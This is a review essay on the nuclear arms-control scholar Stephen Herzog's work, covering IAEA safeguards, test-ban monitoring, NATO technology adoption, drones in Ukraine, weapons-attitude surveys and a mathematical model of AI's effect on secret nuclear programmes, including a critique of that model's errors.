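# Stephen Herzog on Nuclear Arms Control, Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies

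## Herzog's career and the practice of nuclear verification

Stephen Herzog is a scholar of nuclear arms control who worked as a verification official for the US government before moving into research. Arms control is agreed or voluntary restraint on the development, possession, testing or use of weapons. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Most of Herzog's publications concern nuclear treaties, nuclear strategy and public opinion on nuclear weapons. More recently, Herzog and several co-authors have also written about artificial intelligence (AI), particularly how it could affect the spread of nuclear and biological weapons.

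The last arms control treaty between the two largest nuclear powers had expired by April 2026 with nothing to replace it, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), a guide from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). Nonproliferation, the effort to stop more states or groups from acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, has a better record than arms control. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. John F. Kennedy expected 15, 25 or more, as Herzog pointed out in *Nuclear Threats*, an interview on Middlebury College's New Frontiers podcast that predates the Iran war of February 2026.

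### Career

Before starting a doctorate, Herzog worked at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, and at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the US Department of Energy that maintains American warheads and runs nonproliferation programmes. At the NNSA, Herzog directed scientific cooperation to support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions. In *A Way Forward With North Korea*, Herzog (2018) recalls leading technical delegations to the Caucasus, Central Asia, Europe, the Middle East, South Asia and Southeast Asia to improve the monitoring of explosions and prepare for future inspections.

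Herzog then earned a doctorate in political science at Yale. The Belfer Center, Harvard's institute for international security research, lists two predoctoral fellowships there between 2019 and 2021 and a book in progress on multilateral nuclear arms control. Herzog next became a senior researcher at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, and in July 2024 moved to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute at Middlebury. The centre's announcement, *CNS Welcomes Dr. Stephen Herzog as Professor of the Practice* (2024), already listed the spread of emerging technologies among Herzog's subjects. The centre now names Herzog as director of its Vermont office, which it planned to open in the fall of 2026, and as editor-in-chief of its journal, *The Nonproliferation Review*.

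Herzog's writing reflects his years in government. In 2018 he wrote that verification measures "are the heart of nuclear arms control", more important than pledges or even treaty texts. His example was New START, the US-Russian treaty that has since lapsed. The treaty ran to 17 pages, and its protocol added 165 more on inspections, telemetry (the data a missile transmits during a test flight) and other checks.

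### Checking a civilian nuclear programme

Most nuclear verification deals with states that have no nuclear weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), these states promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) describe these safeguards before discussing how AI might affect them.

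The state first declares its nuclear sites and materials. Inspectors then visit the declared sites periodically and compare the operating records with what they find. Between visits, seals reveal whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. Governments with advanced intelligence services also gather information through national technical means, which are their own monitoring tools, such as reconnaissance satellites and signals intelligence, and they often share the results with international authorities.

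Nearly all of this effort goes into tracking fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A bomb needs this material, and it is hard to obtain. A state can enrich uranium, usually in halls of fast-spinning centrifuges that raise the share of the isotope uranium-235, or it can run uranium through a reactor and chemically separate plutonium from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. Both routes give off detectable emissions or require large installations that outsiders can observe. Weaponisation, the final work of assembling a deliverable weapon, can take place in small laboratories or scattered facilities. Monitors therefore concentrate on the earlier stage, where, as Allison and Herzog put it, fissile material production serves as both a constraint and a warning sign. The drawback is that once a state has enough material, the remaining steps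 are the ones outsiders see least well.

How well outsiders can monitor a state's nuclear activities also affects which strategy it tries. Allison and Herzog borrow three terms for these strategies from the political scientist Vipin Narang. A state that is "hedging" builds up advanced capability under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a weapon. "Hiding" means pursuing the bomb in secret, in the hope of presenting the world with a finished arsenal. "Sprinting" means racing for it openly, because the government cares more about speed than about avoiding discovery. A hedging state may start to hide if monitoring weakens, and a hiding state that fears exposure may decide to sprint.

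### Iraq and the limits of declared sites

In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had been running an extensive secret nuclear programme. Safeguards had largely missed it, although inspectors had been visiting the country's declared facilities. The failure came more from the design of the system than from careless inspection. Counting material at a declared site can show that a declaration is accurate but not that it is complete, and Iraq had built undeclared sites and bought equipment abroad. North Korea's activities in the early 1990s raised the same problem.

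Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA broader authority to inspect. It applies only in states that consent to it, so the states that most need inspecting can stay outside it. The later discoveries of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's smuggling network and of covert nuclear work in Iran pushed monitors towards open-source intelligence and data analysis. Each improvement followed a failure, a pattern that Allison and Herzog build into their model of AI and proliferation.

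The two write that the older toolkit proved "relatively robust" at detecting violations during the late Cold War and into the 1990s. That assessment is generous given the case of Iraq, and any such record is incomplete because it cannot include undetected violations. On *Better know a non-nuke*, a podcast of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Herzog (2025) discussed Iraq with Hans Blix, who led the IAEA when the country's nuclear programme came to light. The episode's description presents the case as evidence of both the strengths and the limits of nonproliferation.

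### Listening for nuclear tests

The test ban, on which Herzog worked in government, poses an easier technical problem. A nuclear explosion is a single violent event, and it sends signals a long way. The CTBT opened for signature in 1996, and its organisation in Vienna has built an International Monitoring System to catch those signals anywhere on Earth. Herzog (2017), in *The Nuclear Test Ban*, gives the planned network as 337 facilities, of which 285 had certification at the time:

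| Technology | What it picks up | Planned facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves travelling through the ground | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound travelling through the oceans | 11 stations |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 stations |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 stations and 16 laboratories |

The first three technologies record waveforms, which analysts use to locate an event and judge whether it was natural or man-made. A man-made event could still be a large chemical explosion. If the radionuclide stations collect the right radioactive particles or noble gases, analysts have what Herzog calls the "smoking gun", proof that the explosion was nuclear.

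Stations send their data by satellite to a centre in Vienna, which shares the raw data and its own event bulletins with member states. The organisation's staff do not decide whether a state has broken the treaty. Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection will need 30 of the 51 votes on an Executive Council of states. Herzog therefore emphasises national data centres, where a country's own scientists can examine the evidence before its diplomats vote. In 2017 only 129 of the 183 signatories had one. Herzog also wanted Washington to press for the missing stations in countries such as Egypt and Pakistan, and to help allies build extra ones outside the official network.

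North Korea has provided the main test of how well the system works. Herzog (2018), in *After the Summit*, reports that the network detected all six North Korean nuclear explosions and located them precisely, and Zerbo (2018), who then headed the test-ban organisation, says the same. After the fifth explosion, in September 2016, 25 stations were contributing data within hours. Herzog also relies on a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, whose experts found that even an advanced nuclear power such as Russia would have great difficulty carrying out militarily significant tests unnoticed. Two evasion methods often come up in this debate. A state could set off the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock, or hide the explosion behind a mining blast. Herzog saw no convincing evidence that any state could count on either method.

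North Korea is a favourable case, as Herzog acknowledges, because it has few earthquakes to confuse with explosions. His claim is also limited to "militarily significant" explosions, whereas the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and the dispute is now about the very small ones. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, cites a 2020 State Department finding that Russia had carried out "nuclear weapons-related experiments that have created nuclear yield". In October 2025 President Trump suggested that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis". Kimball (2025), who directs the Arms Control Association and supports the treaty, also treats very low-yield tests as a serious problem, and proposes technical talks among the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, with confidence-building measures at former test sites.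 Herzog's claim holds for explosions large enough to teach a state much about a new weapon, but it leaves open whether anyone can verify a ban on even the smallest explosions from a distance.

Inspectors also cannot yet inspect sites, because the treaty has never entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear expertise. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), nine of those ratifications are missing, including Russia's, which it withdrew. Herzog blames the way governments bargain over large treaties, saying that "sometimes perfect is the enemy of the good". In his account, each government fears that the agreement will bind it but not its rival, so each insists that the rival join first, and the list of required members grows until any one of 44 states can block the treaty.

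The closure of North Korea's nuclear test site shows what inspectors would add. In May 2018 North Korea blew up tunnels at Punggye-ri while about two dozen foreign journalists watched from 500 metres away. It had withdrawn its invitations to American and South Korean experts. Satellite images showed ruined entrances, but the tunnels behind them might have survived. According to Herzog, trained inspectors could, for example, have used ground-penetrating radar and measurements of magnetic and gravitational fields to find hidden cavities, and portable seismic and radiation sensors to watch the site afterwards. He wanted North Korea to join the test ban treaty and let the treaty's specialists in.

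Herzog based the proposal on the argument that testing is "highly concentrated", whereas at least 141 known sites across North Korea had some connection with the weapons programme. The government might open one site even if it would never open all of them. Herzog thought a second, secret test site unlikely "in the age of satellite imagery supported by machine learning algorithms", though not impossible.

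### States that could build a bomb but have not

Inspections and sensors are good at showing what a state is doing now, but much less useful for showing what it could do next year. As Carlson (2022) explains, a state that can enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for peaceful purposes could decide to use the same plants to make weapons. Specialists call this nuclear latency. Even if such a state has no interest in a bomb, its neighbours still face the possibility that it could build one.

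Herzog (2020), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation 'Danger Zone'*, proposes that the risk of proliferation is greatest in a "danger zone" that a state passes through while mastering the fuel cycle, the chain of steps that includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use. A state below a certain technical threshold probably cannot build a weapon, and one that passes through the zone without building one will probably not do so later. Herzog supports this with a preliminary analysis based on a Nuclear Fuel Cycle Index, a rough measure of a country's capabilities meant to complement political judgement, and discusses the implications for Iran, Saudi Arabia, Japan and South Korea.

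The evidence for this appealing idea is inevitably thin, because so few states have ever built nuclear weapons. It is also unclear what the pattern means, since states that mastered the fuel cycle and stopped there may have stopped because they felt safe. If so, their restraint will last only as long as they feel safe. Herzog has since raised a similar worry, that US allies in Europe and East Asia may consider nuclear weapons if they come to doubt American protection. Japan and South Korea are among these allies.

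In *Layered Verification*, written for the London research group VERTIC, Herzog (2025) asks how a world that had abolished nuclear weapons could stay that way, a principle diplomats call irreversibility. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, trace the principle to arms control talks between Washington and Moscow in the 1990s. Herzog's main concern is states with advanced civilian nuclear programmes. They could also make a bomb, so he thinks they would need to be watched closely, along with the former nuclear powers.

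The remedy is several overlapping sets of checks, some international and some designed for a particular country, so that if one misses an attempt to cross the nuclear threshold, another has a fair chance of detecting it. In a hypothetical case where three independent checks each miss a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. The benefit disappears if a single trick defeats all three, which is a reason to use different kinds of checks. Herzog concedes that the system would be costly and imperfect, but argues that it could reduce the risk to a politically acceptable level for less than today's nuclear deterrent forces cost.

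The 2020 article argues that states beyond the danger zone are unlikely to build weapons, yet the 2025 report proposes extra scrutiny for them. This may be because the first state to cheat in a disarmed world would have the only bomb, so even a small probability of cheating would justify a good deal of checking.

### Why a nuclear programme leaves evidence

Allison and Herzog argue that nonproliferation monitoring has succeeded in the past because fissile material is difficult to acquire and the plants that make it are large and visible. Test ban monitoring also relies on physical evidence, since an explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive gas whether or not the government responsible admits to it. Verification is less effective where these conditions are weaker, as in the final assembly of a weapon.

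In the test-ban articles, Herzog mentions AI only as an aid to reading satellite images and does not use these conditions to compare it with nuclear weapons. AI is absent from the abstracts of the danger-zone article and *Layered Verification*. Allison and Herzog discuss the two technologies together, but they ask whether AI will make a secret nuclear programme easier to hide or easier to find. The idea that AI itself would be harder to verify than a bomb programme is therefore the reader's inference from these works. The inference has some merit because a trained model is a computer file, and copying it produces no gas or seismic waves. It is weaker for the training of the largest models, which requires scarce chips and data centres big enough to see from orbit.

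## Interviews and surveys on military innovation and weapons

In their work together, Herzog and Dominika Kunertova treat AI as one of several technologies that armed forces are trying to use. Kunertova, then a colleague at ETH Zurich, had earlier worked for NATO in Brussels and in Norfolk, Virginia. They wrote about how the alliance looks for new technology and how much difference such technology has made in Ukraine. With other co-authors, Herzog has also surveyed people about which weapons they are willing to see used.

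### How NATO looks for new technology

*NATO and Emerging Technologies* (Herzog and Kunertova, 2024) examines how the alliance was changing the way it develops and adopts what it calls emerging and disruptive technologies. A 2019 NATO road map listed seven: AI, autonomy, biotechnology, data, hypersonics, quantum technology and space. Herzog and Kunertova read the alliance's strategy documents and interviewed eight unnamed senior officials in Brussels in March 2023.

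They found that the source of innovation had moved from defence contractors to civilian companies. During the Cold War, NATO began with a platform, such as an aircraft or a missile, that had to outperform its Soviet counterpart. Defence contractors, mostly American, built it, and civilian companies then borrowed from military research. Now large technology firms and start-ups do much of the important work for civilian customers, and armed forces adopt the results. One official told them that something new was replacing the tightly controlled military-industrial complex.

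NATO's leaders were slow to take this up. Its 2010 strategic concept, the document that sets the alliance's priorities, mentioned emerging technologies only once, in passing, whereas the 2022 version makes technological primacy a condition of success in battle. In June 2021 NATO leaders launched the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA). Companies compete to solve problems that NATO sets, and in return it offers grants, advice on defence work and access to military users. Twenty-three members also agreed to put €1 billion over fifteen years into a fund for start-ups. These are small sums. DIANA's budget was €50 million, while DARPA, the US defence research agency to which officials compare it, had more than $4 billion a year.

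NATO also needs the firms more than many of them need NATO. Young programmers often dislike military work, and in October 2022 Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their products. By April 2024 the alliance had published four codes of responsible use, for AI, autonomous systems, quantum technologies, and biotechnology and human enhancement. It hoped to shape international norms and convince companies that it was an ethical customer. But NATO cannot enforce the codes, because each member applies them through its own authorities. Herzog's later proposals for AI would place duties on the companies themselves.

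Speed and staffing are further problems. Military procurement takes years, while commercial firms work in cycles of months. NATO has so few specialists that roughly a quarter of its personnel learned on the job while drawing up and carrying out its 2021 technology strategy. NATO's Science and Technology Organization did not help draft the 2019 road map, which may explain why the road map's list includes "data" and "space", neither of which is a technology.

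Eight interviews are a narrow basis for an account of a 32-country alliance. Officials who run a new programme have reason to describe it as a break with the past, and the strategy documents are a weak check on their claims because they come from the same institution. The article also cites its interview with one official about twice as often as any other. The officials are more persuasive in their admissions than in their stated ambitions, because they gain little by revealing that NATO left its own scientists out. Herzog and Kunertova leave the question of whether the new model works to later studies.

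Their article describes NATO as of April 2024. In March 2025 the alliance bought a version of Maven, data-analysis and targeting software from the American firm Palantir, adding to its reliance on commercial suppliers. At the Hague summit that June, its leaders endorsed a plan to address the slow procurement the article describes by bringing new technology into service within about two years.

### New technology in Ukraine

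Palantir was already working in Ukraine, where a military's dependence on private firms had become a practical matter. In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, Kunertova and Herzog (2024) asked whether new technology had reduced the uncertainty of combat, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz compared to fog. They reasoned that a new weapon might change the balance of forces enough to make the outcome easier to predict, or that new sensors and software might let commanders see more of the battlefield.

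A pilot wearing video goggles can steer a small drone costing about $400 into a target. Expert Ukrainian units hit their targets 70% to 80% of the time, but new units whose commanders owed their posts to political connections managed 10% to 15%. Cold drains the batteries, jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and no drone can hold territory. The large Turkish drones that made headlines early in the war soon became easy targets for air defences and electronic warfare.

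Phones and commercial satellites gave Ukraine much information, on terms that private companies set. SpaceX refused to let Ukraine use its Starlink satellites for drone strikes over Crimea. Some satellite imagery on social media also had dubious labels or false locations.

AI mostly helped sort data. Palantir's software combined information from many sources and supported most of Ukraine's targeting, while other firms supplied tools to recognise faces and analyse Russian radio traffic. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone could identify 64 types of target, but it passed them to human-piloted drones to strike. Russia appears to have fielded its Lancet-3, which was supposed to find and attack targets without human help, too early and then had to recall it. Kunertova and Herzog add that decoys and false data can fool such systems. They conclude that AI is "a good soldier but a bad general", mainly because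 machine learning finds patterns in past data, while a commander has to reason about situations that nobody has seen before.

Russia deliberately created some of the uncertainty about its Kinzhal missile. The Kinzhal is a modified version of an existing ballistic missile, but Moscow presented it as a new hypersonic weapon that no defence could stop. Ukraine shot down seven with an old American Patriot system.

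The paper's title makes a modest claim that this evidence supports well. Surveillance drones exposed troops as never before, and both armies learned to disperse and deceive, so the uncertainty changed form. In places the authors make the stronger claim that new technology has thickened the fog of war. That is harder to accept, since they do not measure what commanders knew with and without these tools, and a technology can help a general locate the enemy even if it doesn't win the war. Much of the evidence on AI comes from press reports up to early 2024, so the conclusion about AI in the role of a general applies to the systems of that time.

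### American attitudes to six types of weapon

Leaders may have to defend a weapon's use to the public, so the decision to use it does not depend only on whether it works. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) surveyed 1,046 American adults online in January 2023, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. They compared nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional and cyber weapons. None of these types is defined by AI or autonomy, and the paper leaves lethal autonomous systems and drones to future research.

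They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of an option to estimate the effect of each. Respondents read that Japan was in conflict with China and Russia in the East China Sea and that the United States was considering a strike on an enemy munitions factory. The target country, the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths varied. Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 to 5, and chose one from each pair.

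| Change in the strike | Average change in approval, on the 5-point scale |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
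| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

The design holds deaths and effectiveness constant, so the differences between weapons come from the weapon's name and the short description that respondents read. Respondents chose a less reliable non-nuclear strike over a nuclear strike with a high chance of success 76% of the time.

Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties matter most and weapon type second. This matches respondents' own accounts, in which 71.4% called casualties very important and 57.6% said the same of weapon type. The ratings fit the conclusion less well, because switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval more than raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". Cyber weapons were rated slightly higher than conventional ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

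The paper attributes the aversion to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly to moral norms. It notes that respondents expected retaliation at almost the same rate whatever the weapon, about 87% for conventional strikes and 88% for chemical ones. But the survey did not measure how severe they expected the retaliation to be. Someone who expects a nuclear strike to bring a nuclear reply has a selfish reason to oppose it, and the survey cannot separate that reason from moral revulsion.

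### Support for both deterrence and disarmament

Earlier American surveys had found much more willingness to use nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues suggest that this is partly because those surveys often offered one alternative or none, while theirs offered five. The form of the question matters just as much in the largest of these studies. In June 2023 Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog (2026), in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries:

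- Europe: Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Slovakia, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- Asia, the Middle East and Oceania: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey
- Africa: Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa
- The Americas: Brazil, Mexico and the United States

The samples ranged from 810 people in Taiwan to 2,011 in the United States and matched each country's age and gender distributions. The study was observational, meaning that the researchers recorded opinions without randomly assigning respondents to different scenarios.

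In every country, between 68% and 85% of respondents supported the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing, using or threatening to use them. Yet majorities in eight countries wanted their government to build nuclear weapons or expand its existing arsenal: Egypt (85%), Saudi Arabia (79%), India (75%), South Korea (69%), Turkey (66%), Indonesia (62%), Taiwan (60%) and Nigeria (56%). Across the whole sample, 45% strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons could be morally justified, and another 20% somewhat disagreed. Even so, 53% would approve of the United States using them after a conventional attack on an ally.

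Sukin and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 3 on support for deterrence and again on support for disarmament. In every country, most people scored at least one point on both. This is good evidence that the public does not divide into one camp for deterrence and another for disarmament, but it does not show that people contradict themselves. An Egyptian who wanted Washington to cut its arsenal and Cairo to build one would score on both scales without contradiction. The researchers recognize this and acknowledge that they cannot tell which reasoning lies behind the answers. They ran the survey while Russia was making nuclear threats over Ukraine. They see this as an advantage because people were paying attention, but it may have raised support for deterrence above its usual level.

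### Whether policymakers follow public opinion

These attitudes matter in practice only if officials respond to them. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, including Herzog (2025), tested whether they do, using sitting British parliamentarians and government employees in Britain and the United States. Participants considered three hypothetical crises in which the researchers varied how strongly the public backed a nuclear strike (Peace Research Center Prague, *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?*, 2025).

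The effect was clearest in a scenario where Iran had used chemical weapons. Participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear response were significantly more likely to endorse one and to believe that their country would carry it out. After a North Korean nuclear attack, public support had a statistically significant effect on British officials but not on American officials or British parliamentarians. In the third scenario, a crisis between India and Pakistan, all the groups found Indian nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public supported them.

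Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the difference to public opinion, but the experiment measured only answers on a questionnaire. In a real crisis, a leader would have intelligence reports, contact with allies and conflicting advice, and few of those surveyed would be making the decision. Work by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, prominent researchers on nuclear opinion, gives another reason for caution. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, reports their finding that counterarguments largely erased the effect of most messages about nuclear use on the public. A warning that an American strike would encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies did have a lasting effect.

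The experiment also drew criticism from Florian Eblenkamp of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Herzog (2026) replied in *Public Opinion, Nuclear Weapon Use, and the Perils of Selective Reading*, discussing the study's design and interpretation and arguing for keeping analysis separate from advocacy. Peace Research Center Prague's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article "Atomic Responsiveness"* presents the exchange.

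### Public opinion and AI weapons

None of the three surveys includes questions about governing AI. By contrast, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study by other researchers, covers military AI directly. One of its questions is whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. The study's questions measure objections of principle, and the researchers note that these questions are less suited to detecting opposition that depends on how well the weapons perform or how many civilians they kill.

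Herzog and his co-authors do speculate about AI when they discuss their results. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, they suggest that Americans accept cyber attacks because the attacks seem limited and bloodless, and that AI-enabled attacks that caused lasting harm to civilians could change that view.

It seems reasonable to infer that public revulsion might restrain leaders from using AI weapons if people came to see them as a separate and horrifying kind of weapon, although none of these surveys tests this. That change in perception may be hard to bring about, because AI is often a component of a missile, a drone or a cyber operation, and Americans already tolerate conventional and cyber weapons more than the other types in the survey.

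## A mathematical model of AI and secret nuclear programmes

Allison and Herzog's 2025 article in *Risk Analysis* uses a mathematical model to examine whether AI could help more states build a nuclear bomb in secret. The model describes a race between hiding a nuclear programme and finding it. Most other research on AI and nuclear weapons concerns existing arsenals and whether AI might make a crisis harder to control. The Society for Risk Analysis gave Allison and Herzog's article a best-paper award (Herzog, 2025, *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*).

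### Why hiding might improve faster than finding

Proliferation-enabling technologies (PETs) make a secret weapons programme easier to run or hide, while detection-enhancing technologies (DETs) make one easier to find. AI can serve either purpose. PETs include 3D printing, computer-controlled machine tools, simulation software and large language models. DETs include commercial satellites that photograph the ground daily, heat sensors, and software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases.

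Allison and Herzog worry most about language models because building a weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A model trained on scientific papers and technical manuals might supply some of it. Companies could produce such a model without intending to. They have little reason to build specialised weapons software, which has few customers, but they train general models on all of mathematics, coding and science because broad ability earns more money. Those models gain some competence relevant to weapons as a result.

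PETs therefore tend to grow smoothly, at the pace of commercial AI. DETs, which depend on governments and international agencies, have tended to improve in jumps after a crisis, as safeguards did after Iraq. Allison and Herzog connect this to the pacing problem, the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Verification agencies are slow both to regulate new PETs and to adopt new DETs. A promising detection algorithm may sit unused for years while officials validate it or argue about sovereignty.

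### How the model works

The model gives each side a score. P(t) is the PET score t years after 2025, and D(t) is the DET score. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index (RAI):

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

A positive value favours concealment. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at 20 − 50 = −30. The points have no physical meaning. The starting values reflect a common view among specialists that detectors are well ahead today.

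P follows a logistic curve, which climbs almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The ceiling of 120 represents physical limits, because even a state with perfect design advice has to obtain and process nuclear material. The growth rate, g, depends on what happens to AI:

- **Limited AI:** models level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. PETs double roughly every three years (g = 0.23).
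- **Disruptive AI:** steady commercial progress continues, and PETs double about every 25 months (g = 0.33).
- **Transformative AI:** AI helps to improve AI, and PETs double every seven months (g = 1.19).

These doubling times leave out the effect of the ceiling, which slows growth somewhat from the start. D rises in steps, from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these steps to two past advances, the swabbing of sites for nuclear traces and the routine use of high-resolution satellite imagery.

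The index then determines the chance that monitors detect a secret programme:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection never falls below 10%, since any programme might be revealed inadvertently. Above that minimum, it rises steeply with the monitors' relative capability, from 12% when they are ten points behind to 98% when they are ten points ahead.

The next input is the rate of attempts, which Allison and Herzog assume is 0.05 a year worldwide, or one every twenty years. This figure comes from about ten technically advanced states that understand the whole fuel cycle but have no nuclear weapons, each with a 0.5% chance of trying in a given year. As a check, they count four secret programmes uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began earlier, gives a rate of about 0.06 a year.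 This check misses any programmes that nobody discovered, so the true rate could be higher.

Multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance of missing one, and adding up the result over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

R(10) = ∫₀¹⁰ 0.05 × (1 − chance of detection) dt

The probability of at least one undetected attempt is then P(10) = 1 − e^(−R(10)). (This P is unrelated to the PET score.) The formula treats attempts as independent. Allison and Herzog acknowledge that real attempts are not, and one state's programme can easily give a rival a reason to start its own.

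### A worked example and the full results

In the Limited AI case, PETs reach 55 points and overtake the detectors after about 6.3 years. The detectors rise to 59 in year 7, but by then PETs have reached 60. Concealment has the advantage for the last 3.7 years of the decade, when monitors miss up to 90% of attempts. Multiplying 0.05 × 0.9 × 3.7 gives a rough estimate of 0.17, which matches the R(10) that Allison and Herzog report. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 16%.

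They then test a "moonshot", a programme of large, early detector upgrades worth 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. It raises D to 82 and makes detection more sensitive to the gap between the scores. R(10) drops to 0.003.

This success depends partly on stopping the model at ten years. PETs are at about 80 in year 10 and would pass 82 about four months later. If the same curves continue to year 15 with no further upgrades, R is about 0.2 with the moonshot and 0.4 without it. The moonshot still halves the risk, but it mostly delays the problem.

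In a further set of runs, states respond to the technology. As the RAI approaches and passes 40, the yearly rate of attempts climbs from 0.05 towards 0.20, because two or three more governments decide that they could get away with it. Allison and Herzog call these attempts opportunistic. The table gives R(10) for every combination:

| AI path | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, opportunistic attempts | Moonshot, opportunistic attempts |
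|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

R(10) can exceed 1 because it is an expected number of attempts. A value of 1.44 means a 76% chance of at least one.

The moonshot does almost nothing on the Transformative path when the rate of attempts stays constant. PETs overtake ordinary detectors after about 13 months and upgraded ones after about 17, so the moonshot delays this by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that if PETs grow this fast, governments would do better to slow their growth, through export controls or limits on the release of model weights, and to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. Slowing PETs to the Disruptive path would cut R(10) from 0.40 to 0.26 and make the moonshot worthwhile again. Weakening motives helps at any speed of AI growth,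 because in the model halving the number of states that try also halves the number that succeed.

The case against detectors is weaker when the model includes opportunism. On the Transformative path, the moonshot then lowers R(10) from 1.44 to 0.90, a reduction of about one undetected attempt every two decades. This is the moonshot's largest absolute reduction in the table, though Allison and Herzog still call the remaining risk unacceptably high.

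### How far to trust the numbers

Some of these results follow from the inputs. Without opportunism, R(10) can never exceed 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45, however fast AI improves, and the Transformative figure of 0.40 is close to that limit. The moonshot's failure on the fastest path is also unavoidable, because the upgraded detectors reach at most 82, while PETs can reach 120. Even if all three upgrades arrived on the first day, PETs would overtake the detectors after two years and R(10) would still be about 0.36. Assuming a bigger upgrade would have produced a more hopeful conclusion, and nobody knows how many points a new satellite would add.

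The published article also contains mistakes. Equation 2, an early version of the detection formula, has the wrong sign, so as written it makes detection more likely as proliferators pull ahead. Equation 5 has the correct sign, and the main results are consistent with it. Allison and Herzog also write that the rate of attempts doubles when proliferators lead by about 45 points, but under their equation 6, it doubles at about 33 and has nearly tripled by 45. With the printed settings, that equation gives roughly 0.19, 0.42 and 1.34 for opportunistic attempts with ordinary upgrades, while the table lists 0.17, 0.36 and 1.44, though the order of the three paths is the same.

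A mistake about the 10% floor matters more for policy. Allison and Herzog write that raising the floor to 15% would halve R(10) on the fastest path, but in their formula it would cut R(10) by about 6% on every path. They name the floor as one of the two strongest levers available to governments and recommend wider sampling for radioactive traces. That may well be good policy, but the model gives it only modest support. It gives stronger support to the other lever, reducing opportunism.

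Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic for comparing choices, and a note on their online simulator, *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (2025), describes it as "a conceptual framework, not a forecast". The errors do limited damage to a model used this way. It shows convincingly that if one side improves exponentially and the other in occasional steps, a comfortable lead can disappear within a few years, and that late upgrades may then be of little use. However, a government could not use it to determine whether the chance of a secret bomb is 16% or 33%.

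### Whether states can absorb the technology

The model assumes that better technology gives proliferators a real advantage. Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, doubts this in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. He argues that acquiring a technology is only the start. A state must also put it to use and fit it into a large, complicated programme, while other states try to contain the effects. Weak institutions, bad management or the need for tacit knowledge can each stop the process.

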